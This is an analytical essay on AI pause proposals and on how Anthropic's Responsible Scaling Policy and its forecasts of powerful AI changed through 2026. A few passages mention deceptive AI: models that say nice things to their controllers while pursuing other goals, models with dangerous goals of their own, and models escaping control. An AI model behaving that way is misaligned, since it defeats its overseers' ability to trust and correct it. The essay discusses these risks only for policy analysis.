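Most of the forum debate in September concerned when a pause should start and how it would end. One proposal was to delay the pause until models reached a dangerous level of ability. Alexander calls a version of this the "surgical pause". Researchers learn more about alignment from more advanced models, so an extra six months is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. The length of the pause should depend on how far ahead the developers are. If Western developers are two years ahead of China, they can pause for slightly less than two years and still finish first. A leading laboratory could even do this alone.

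The weakness, as Alexander says, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI will arrive or how large the lead is. Suppose a laboratory expects to build dangerous AI in 24 months and schedules a six-month pause for that date. If it gets there in 12 months, the pause comes a year too late. If it would have taken 36, the laboratory spends the pause studying models that are a year short of dangerous and uses up its lead before it needs it. Tying the pause to a test of the model removes much of this problem, although someone still has to build the test in time.

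A conditional pause also suits people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky supported scaling policies partly for this reason. He listed people who thought the risks were far off or ridiculous, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared most about America staying ahead. None of them would accept an immediate halt, but all could agree that a company should stop if its model turned out to be dangerous and the company lacked adequate protection, though the sceptics would expect this never to happen.

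If the developer expects transformative AI soon, this proposal is more like an immediate pause, because the condition may be met within months and the tests and safeguards have to exist by then. If it expects transformative AI much later, it has nothing to stop yet. The developer doesn't have to change the rule in either case.

### Pausing with no end date

Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) argued that a long pause is needed because people are "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than themselves. Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied how to make such systems safe for two decades, expected there to be very little time to solve that problem once they existed. If he is right, the problem has to be solved beforehand, and a pause should last until then.

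Matthew Barnett thought that a pause without a fixed end was a real possibility and probably a mistake. In Alexander's summary, Barnett argued that temporary bans often become permanent, as with above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering, and that a long ban on AI would either collapse, releasing years of accumulated computing power at once, or require ever harsher international enforcement. Alexander was less worried about harsh enforcement, because he thought even people who dislike AI would not accept a treaty that interfered with their laptops. He worried more about never getting AI at all. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century, which counts against a permanent ban. He still thought that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

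A later forecast makes a pause that starts today harder to sustain, though Bensinger could still be right, since people can be unprepared for something 30 years away. Dangerous systems that need enormous data centres are fairly easy to find, but training gets cheaper every year, so a ban that must hold for decades will eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Alexander tested this with an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative change in 2040. Even when he severely restricted everyone's computing power, he could delay the date only to 2070.

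### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause of either kind. She expected it to make safety research worse, cause a more sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, and shift research to illegal laboratories and less careful countries.

Belrose argued that research depends on feedback, because engineers rarely get a complex system right first time and have to build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause would confine researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and produced theories that, in her view, were mostly useless or misleading. Karnofsky's fourth step, that by 2023 there was plenty to study, answers this argument, though he doesn't address it to her. Several commenters also doubted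 her evidence about GPT-4. They argued that a model's good behaviour can't settle whether it is aligned, because it may have learned to say nice things to the people who control it while still having other goals.

The sudden jump is the compute overhang again, this time with figures. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. This counts against a long pause that doesn't cover chips. The pause Karnofsky described a month later does cover them, but Belrose's essay had already argued that a pause should be judged in its realistic form, and that hardware research is politically much harder to pause because hardware has so many other uses.

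Manheim complained that she was attacking a straw man. He wanted restrictions as a stopgap on the way to an international agreement, not a temporary halt in a few countries. She replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean an agreement will follow. Another commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and human cloning. These examples show that bans can work, but not that a ban on AI would, because neither is worth as much to an army as AI would be.

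Belrose also opposed even a worldwide pause that worked. In the comments, Belrose put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at 30–40%, and the chance of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. On those figures, even a pause that removed all the alignment risk would add far more risk than it removed. If the two disasters are equally bad and the alignment risk is instead in Karnofsky's range of 10–90%, the same pause would be worth it at the top of the range but not at the bottom. The two therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is and how a ban would be enforced, rather than about when transformative AI will arrive.

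Neither a shorter nor a longer forecast would have won her over. She thought persuading every government was even less plausible if AGI was three to ten years away. If AGI is much further off, GPT-4 is a poorer guide to the systems that matter, and her objection about research gets stronger.

### If transformative AI were 20 years away

How much of Karnofsky's argument applies to a developer with a later forecast depends on the details of that forecast. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance within the next three years is then 1 − 0.5^(3/20), or about 10%, and within four it is 13%. Karnofsky's first premise is still roughly true, and so is what he builds on it. To escape the argument, a developer that expects transformative AI in the 2040s would also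 have to be confident that it won't arrive sooner.

Suppose a developer is confident, on good evidence, that transformative AI is about twenty years away. Then the claim that it might be a few years away is false. Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 10% chance of disaster also no longer applies as it stands, because he made it for AI developed soon and on the present course. Twenty years of work might lower the risk considerably.

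If transformative AI is 20 years away, the claim that protections can't be ready in time is doubtful, but it could still be true. Twenty years is probably enough to improve information security, but it may not be enough for alignment. Karnofsky himself said that "even decades might or might not be enough time to prepare". Suppose there is a 25% chance that getting ready takes 5 years, a 25% chance that it takes 15 and a 50% chance that it takes 40. The world would certainly be unready if AI arrived in three years, and would have a 50% chance of being unready if it arrived in 20. If an unready world faces a 30% risk of catastrophe and a ready one faces none, the later arrival halves the risk from 30% to 15%, which is still far more than people accept from any other industry.

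The case for stopping *now* fails most clearly, because the next model is unlikely to be transformative and researchers would learn more by pausing later, when they have better models to study. But a system can be catastrophic without being transformative, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and a forecast of transformative AI is of little use in predicting that risk. The developer would still have to test its next model before assuming that it could go ahead.

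So the duty to halt immediately would lapse, but the developer would still have to stop before building anything whose catastrophic risk was more than negligible, whether that point came in 2027 or 2046. It would also have to use the extra years to prepare, because 20 years in which nobody works on safeguards are no better than three. And it would have a weaker excuse for not arranging a joint pause. Belrose thought a worldwide agreement especially unlikely within three to ten years, but a developer with 20 years has much longer to help negotiate one.

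## Capability thresholds instead of dates in Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that used tests of its models to decide when to pause. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability and the safeguards for that level weren't ready. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and in February 2026 it made the promise to pause depend on what its competitors do.

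### Safety levels and tests

Anthropic built the policy from what it called if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. If a model had that capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Each set of safeguards was an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it did not yet know which safeguards models several generations away would need. According to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

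According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic early on had to test its models every three months, or whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Because a model might cross a threshold between tests, Anthropic also wanted a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute.

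This design seems to make forecasts unnecessary, because the test's result doesn't depend on when the company expects transformative AI. If progress is faster than anyone predicted, the company reaches the threshold sooner and has to act sooner. It also can't put off the duty by changing its forecast, as OpenAI could under its Charter.

### Safeguards take time to build

The company still needs a forecast to decide when to start work on the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take 12 months to build and the company expects a model to cross the threshold in 15 months. It can wait three months before starting. If it does, and a model crosses the threshold after nine months instead, the safeguards will be only half finished.

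Those periods are realistic. Anthropic's teams were already building the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), but the company did not activate them until May 2025. Safeguards for higher levels will probably take longer. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

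The buffer also depended on a forecast, because how long it lasts depends on how fast AI improves. In an illustration in Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, the sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or nearly ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts less than five months. Safeguards that take eight months to build would be ready in time at the first speed but about three months late at the second.

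In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how capabilities would grow with scale. It had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, dropped the figure and required Anthropic to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. That argument still depends on a judgment about how quickly the next model will improve.

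Under the 2023 policy, a bad forecast mainly hurt Anthropic. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company had to stop until they were, which in the example above would mean a six-month delay. It therefore had a strong reason to start work on the safeguards early. If a developer doesn't have to pause, it carries on with half-built safeguards and everyone else bears the risk. Accurate forecasts therefore matter more when a company's promise to stop is weaker.

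### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that requirement with two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

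The lists hardly differ on dangers that already exist. Where models could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic keeps safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the industry standard.

The lists differ most on AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The industry standard calls for a strong argument that using or stealing the models would not make anyone, even someone backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also covers insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and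 publish the results. Anthropic could do all of this and continue without pausing, even if it concluded that its models still fell short of the industry standard.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. Governments had also moved slowly, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined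 ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated public goals that are "not hard commitments". For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, due by 1 January 2027, for the company's own methods to match all the outside participants in its bug bounty at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The company met this goal on 6 October 2026. The policy has dates again, but they apply to safeguards, and a model may still arrive before its safeguards are ready.

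The second document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether their benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may sometimes judge that the risk from the whole industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its competitors' models would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it has done to warn the public, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

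### What Appendix A promises

What remains of Anthropic's promise to pause is in Appendix A, which sets out what the company will do in three situations. Version 3.0 of the policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have grounds to believe | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
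| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

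Anthropic makes no commitment to delay when its competitors are close behind and careless, which is the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for. The second commitment is also easy to escape, because it applies only if *every* competitor with such a model is careful. If four were careful and a fifth was not, Anthropic would no longer have to match the four.

The wording also changes how Anthropic handles unclear evidence. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had passed an ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Appendix A requires it to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies, and says it will then use its judgment, so uncertainty no longer automatically leads to caution.

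Both commitments to delay also depend on forecasts. Anthropic has to predict whether it will "imminently" have a highly capable model and whether a competitor will "soon" have one. The 2023 promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Appendix A resembles OpenAI's Charter in relying on forecasts, although Anthropic promises to slow down when it is ahead, not when a rival is.

### Later versions and a threshold met by forecast

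Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, guaranteed access to a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

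Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it concedes has been difficult to define. Version 3.1 clarified that the company meant a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. By version 3.4, there were two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI improving twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend would have to point to still faster progress. The threshold would not apply if AI tools sped up research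 dramatically but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining.

Because the capability threshold includes the word "expect", a company can reach it on the basis of a forecast, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

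Expectations are worth counting because, by the time a benchmark shows that progress has accelerated, the research responsible is already finished. Anthropic disclosed that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. A forecast gives earlier warning but is much harder for outsiders to check. Even the measured pace was in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of the report, against a threshold of 2. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

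The public can't settle the question because most of the key evidence is redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern, but it means a company can announce a threshold based on a forecast the public can't examine.

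Under the 2023 design, a company that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards had to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". The first commitment in Appendix A would require a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. It could hardly have had such evidence when OpenAI's leaders had been citing the arrival of AGI since September. The clear consequences are the company's own list of planned safeguards and an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and leaves out important information.

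Anthropic seems to have recognised that rules about individual models are not enough. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic suggested in its roadmap of 19 October that measures on the pace of research may be needed as well as policies against deploying dangerous models.

### Does the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, mainly because it thinks that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer do the safety research they do now. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen.

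The strength of the argument depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If four companies offer similar models and one withdraws, that person can use another, so the withdrawal achieves little.

Loss of control is different, because each developer whose models might escape control adds its own chance of disaster. If four developers each run an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. If one of them pauses, it falls to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it raised the risk from each of the other three from 5% to more than 6.6%. That could happen if they rushed to take the paused company's customers, or missed out on safety methods it would have published. But Anthropic would need to give some reason to think the effect is that large.

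The argument also assumes that the developer has little or no lead. Anthropic accepts this in Appendix A, where it promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. But even a developer with a small lead might keep it after pausing. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system determines the risk, and that this risk is 20% if Anthropic goes ahead now, 5% if it finishes its safeguards first and still wins, and 30% if a careless rival overtakes it. If *p* is the probability that a pause lets the rival overtake, pausing carries a risk of 5% + 25% × *p*, which is less than 20% when *p* is below 60%.

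These numbers are invented, but they show the problem with requiring "clear evidence" of a lead. If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that a rival would overtake it, it would lack clear evidence that it was safely ahead, and Appendix A would let it continue, even though pausing would reduce the risk in this example from 20% to 15%. Like Jackson's doctor, Anthropic should weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and a rule that applies only when it is nearly sure of its lead doesn't do that.

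Taken by itself, the argument could justify almost any level of risk, since a company whose next model carried a 40% risk of catastrophe could point to a rival whose model carried 41%. Every developer can also make the argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops, even if all would prefer a joint halt.

Anthropic accepts some limits, including a promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. But the policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei has said the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. That would not require it to stop if it believed safe AI was possible but expected its next model to be unsafe.

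The board and the trust could refuse to approve a reckless decision, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives reasons to doubt how much protection this offers. On his reading of the October prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down on its own. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have to warn investors of such risks in a prospectus, so this isn't proof of bad faith. But it does mean that Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to reject a unilateral pause even if the safety argument against one were weak.

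The argument also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's account of its own influence. Amodei says that Anthropic starts a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its responsible practices because they want to attract the same staff and customers. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic has that much influence, some companies might also copy a pause, and dropping the promise to pause might encourage others to drop theirs. Amodei could reply that companies would have to give up much more to copy a pause than to copy a safeguard. That is probably true, but it makes the race to the top least useful for the precautions that require the greatest sacrifice.

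### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally was more explicit than Karnofsky's word "implied" suggests, and the public had good reason to take it as a promise. Anthropic's changelog for October 2024 refers to its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless" it had adequate safeguards, and GovAI also describes a commitment to pause.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as a living document. It changed the policy openly, explained why, and did so before reaching the levels where it expected the old rules to become unworkable. Keeping the promise in name while quietly weakening the definition of ASL-4 would have been worse.

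But the timing of the rewrite is awkward, because two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important research threshold. The old policy would have required Anthropic, once a model crossed that threshold, to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. A promise to stop is most valuable when the developer has a lot to lose by stopping and competitors are close. Anthropic gave up its promise as those conditions approached, and the people who had relied on it had no say. Amodei says many of the company's staff joined because of its responsible practices.

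Anthropic is probably best described as having withdrawn the promise before it had to keep it. Whether that counts as breaking the promise matters less than it might seem, because if releasing or training a model without adequate safeguards would wrong the people it endangers, it would do so even if the company had never promised to hold back.

In version 3.1, Anthropic responded to readers of version 3.0 by stating that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, and always had been. But every company is free to pause, and the earlier policy was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to. Amodei responds that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In late November 2026, it also delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for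 latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it to, but six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended halt it promised in 2023.

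## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI and its doubts about society's readiness

Anthropic's scaling policy covers how the company handles particular models. The company's leaders have discussed when powerful AI will arrive mostly in essays, interviews and letters to government. There they use their forecast to argue for faster legislation and against selling chips to China. As of June 2026, they had not treated the forecast as a reason for Anthropic to slow down unilaterally.

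### Five forecasts in 15 months

Anthropic gave its firmest date in March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. It wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Ten months later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* cited the same essay for a weaker claim, that powerful AI "could be" one to two years away. He gave a slightly different version at Davos that month, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a probability that his co-founder Jack Clark gave in May, and Amodei returned to the subject in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

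| When | Who | Forecast | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "We expect" powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, in his essay | It "could be" one to two years away, or considerably further | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest |
| January 2026 | Amodei, at Davos | AI might beat people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer | 2027 or 2028 |
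| May 2026 | Clark | More than 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor | By the end of 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI is likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Only Clark gave a probability, and it was for an AI that trains its successor, a narrower milestone than powerful AI. If the event is equally likely in any month, his 60% chance by the end of 2028 implies about a 50% chance within two years. OpenAI's Charter suggests standing aside for a rival at almost exactly that chance, though the Charter is about AGI rather than Clark's milestone.

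Anthropic's forecast has also moved later. The later end of its range was about two years away in March 2025 and still two years away in June 2026. A company that had promised to halt when powerful AI might be two years away would have halted in March 2025 and would still have been waiting 15 months later. The earlier end of the range moved less, from late 2026 to mid-2027, so the shift may reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than a forecast that always stays two years away, but either way the date would be a poor basis for a promise to pause.

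### How the forecasts have held up

In early December 2026, the period that Anthropic named in March 2025 was under way. Existing models already met parts of Amodei's definition, because they could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone for many hours. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave some of the evidence in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published in June. They reported that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes. It could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that.

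The definition's requirement for judgment is harder to meet, since a Nobel Prize winner is good at choosing what to work on. Favaro and Clark found 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and a newer one did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time.

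In another test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%, using computing that cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. All this evidence is from the spring. By November, Anthropic thought it had met its threshold for automated research, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

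At Davos, Amodei predicted more specifically that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work "end to end" in six to 12 months, or between July 2026 and January 2027. By May, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the results. People still set the goals, and their code reviews had become a bottleneck.

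The forecasts look more plausible now than they did to some careful readers in January. Before most of this evidence existed, Mowshowitz estimated in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He still wanted people to prepare, because he thought the chance was above 1%.

### Waiting for stronger evidence

Anthropic's leaders have revised their forecast dates for powerful AI more than their view of society's readiness. In January, according to Axios, Amodei worried that government, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. At Davos he called the situation "such a crisis" that people should devote almost all their effort to getting through it. In June he welcomed policymakers' new interest in AI but feared that their first measures were at least a year behind the technology's progress.

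He did change his mind about what government should do. In January he wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By June he thought the evidence had become "undeniable", mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He wanted binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with outside testers checking the largest models for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He reserved harsher measures for systems that resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and thought such systems might come "perhaps relatively soon".

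Amodei therefore bases the strictness of the rules on evidence and uses the forecast to argue for moving quickly. The two can conflict. Suppose powerful AI arrives in two years, decisive evidence appears only then, and Congress takes another three years to pass a law. The law would come three years after powerful AI. If Congress instead started now because of the forecast, the law would come one year after.

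Amodei answers that early laws tend to aim at the wrong dangers. He writes that Anthropic has seen this in its own voluntary policies, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while large risks go unnoticed. This is a good argument for flexible laws but a weaker one against a pause, because a developer can stop training without knowing in advance which danger will turn up.

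### "You could just slow down"

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who appeared with Amodei at Davos, expects AGI later than Amodei does. Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and later spoke of five to ten years. He thought that models might still lack one or two ingredients, such as the ability to come up with new theories, and that laboratory experiments would slow progress in the natural sciences. He also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, but said that slowing down would require coordination.

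Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. He asked why, if his own was correct, they couldn't slow down to match Hassabis's. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied, "Well, you could just slow down."

Amodei said they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, he would be competing only with Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

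Two developers whose forecasts for powerful AI were years apart both wanted more time, yet both kept developing it, so their forecasts were not what kept them going. Amodei's answer also left out OpenAI and the other American companies, which would have to agree too. If he was right that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement, they could have started drafting terms without waiting for a change in chip policy.

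### What the Anthropic Institute asked for

Much of the press treated *When AI builds itself* as a call to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development", and Scientific American referred to "the call for a pause". Quartz (2026) described the paper more accurately, as a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down or pause together.

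Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could give people more time to deal with AI's implications. They asked for the *option* to slow or temporarily pause. The Institute would do research and help build systems for checking that developers in other countries had stopped. If such systems existed and the other leading developers slowed down in a way that outsiders could verify, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

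That is a prediction about what Anthropic would do under two conditions, and neither is close to being met. Favaro and Clark give three reasons: a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and anyone who cheats could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify arms agreements, but note that such arrangements took decades to build and "we don't have that long". The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

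A short forecast makes this offer worth less. If verification takes five years to build and AI starts training its successors in two, the moment that worries Anthropic most will come before it could have to honour the offer. Cruder agreements might be quicker to check. For example, inspectors could count destroyed chips more easily than they could establish what a data centre has been computing.

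Other sceptics doubted the forecast itself. Scientific American noted that the paper came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl's complaint that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Anthropic's staff seem sincere, though. When Jacob Coxon left the company in September and accused it of gambling with people's lives, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one.

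### The charge of inconsistency

Critics often say that a company can't hold these views and keep building AI. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", a remark about his motives that also has an argument behind it.

1. Powerful AI may arrive within a year or two, and Anthropic is helping to build it.
2. Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and society is not ready to prevent one.
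3. A company should not help to build such a thing unless its taking part makes a catastrophe less likely, or brings benefits that justify the risk.
4. Anthropic's taking part does neither.
5. So Anthropic should stop.

Amodei has more or less asserted the first two premises himself, and few people would reject the third. The argument therefore depends on whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the AI race. Amodei's conduct fits his beliefs as long as he thinks it is, so "inconsistent" is not quite the right word. But he may be wrong, and a company worth over a trillion dollars has a strong motive to believe that its participation is good for the world.

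### Amodei's reasons, as the date gets nearer

Amodei has long argued that others will build powerful AI anyway. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, if the technology was going to matter this much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Coxon's less flattering version, which appears in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, is that Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

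As transformative AI gets closer, this argument becomes stronger against one company pausing alone, because that company would not have time to catch up. But it becomes weaker against a joint pause, because fewer developers would have to agree, as Altman argued in 2023.

The reason Amodei gave at Davos was the fear that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. In the June essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If that is right, losing the lead just before powerful AI arrives would be a disaster, with no time to win it back. But, as Alexander argued about the surgical pause, how long a country can safely wait depends on the size of its lead, regardless of whether powerful AI is two years away or ten.

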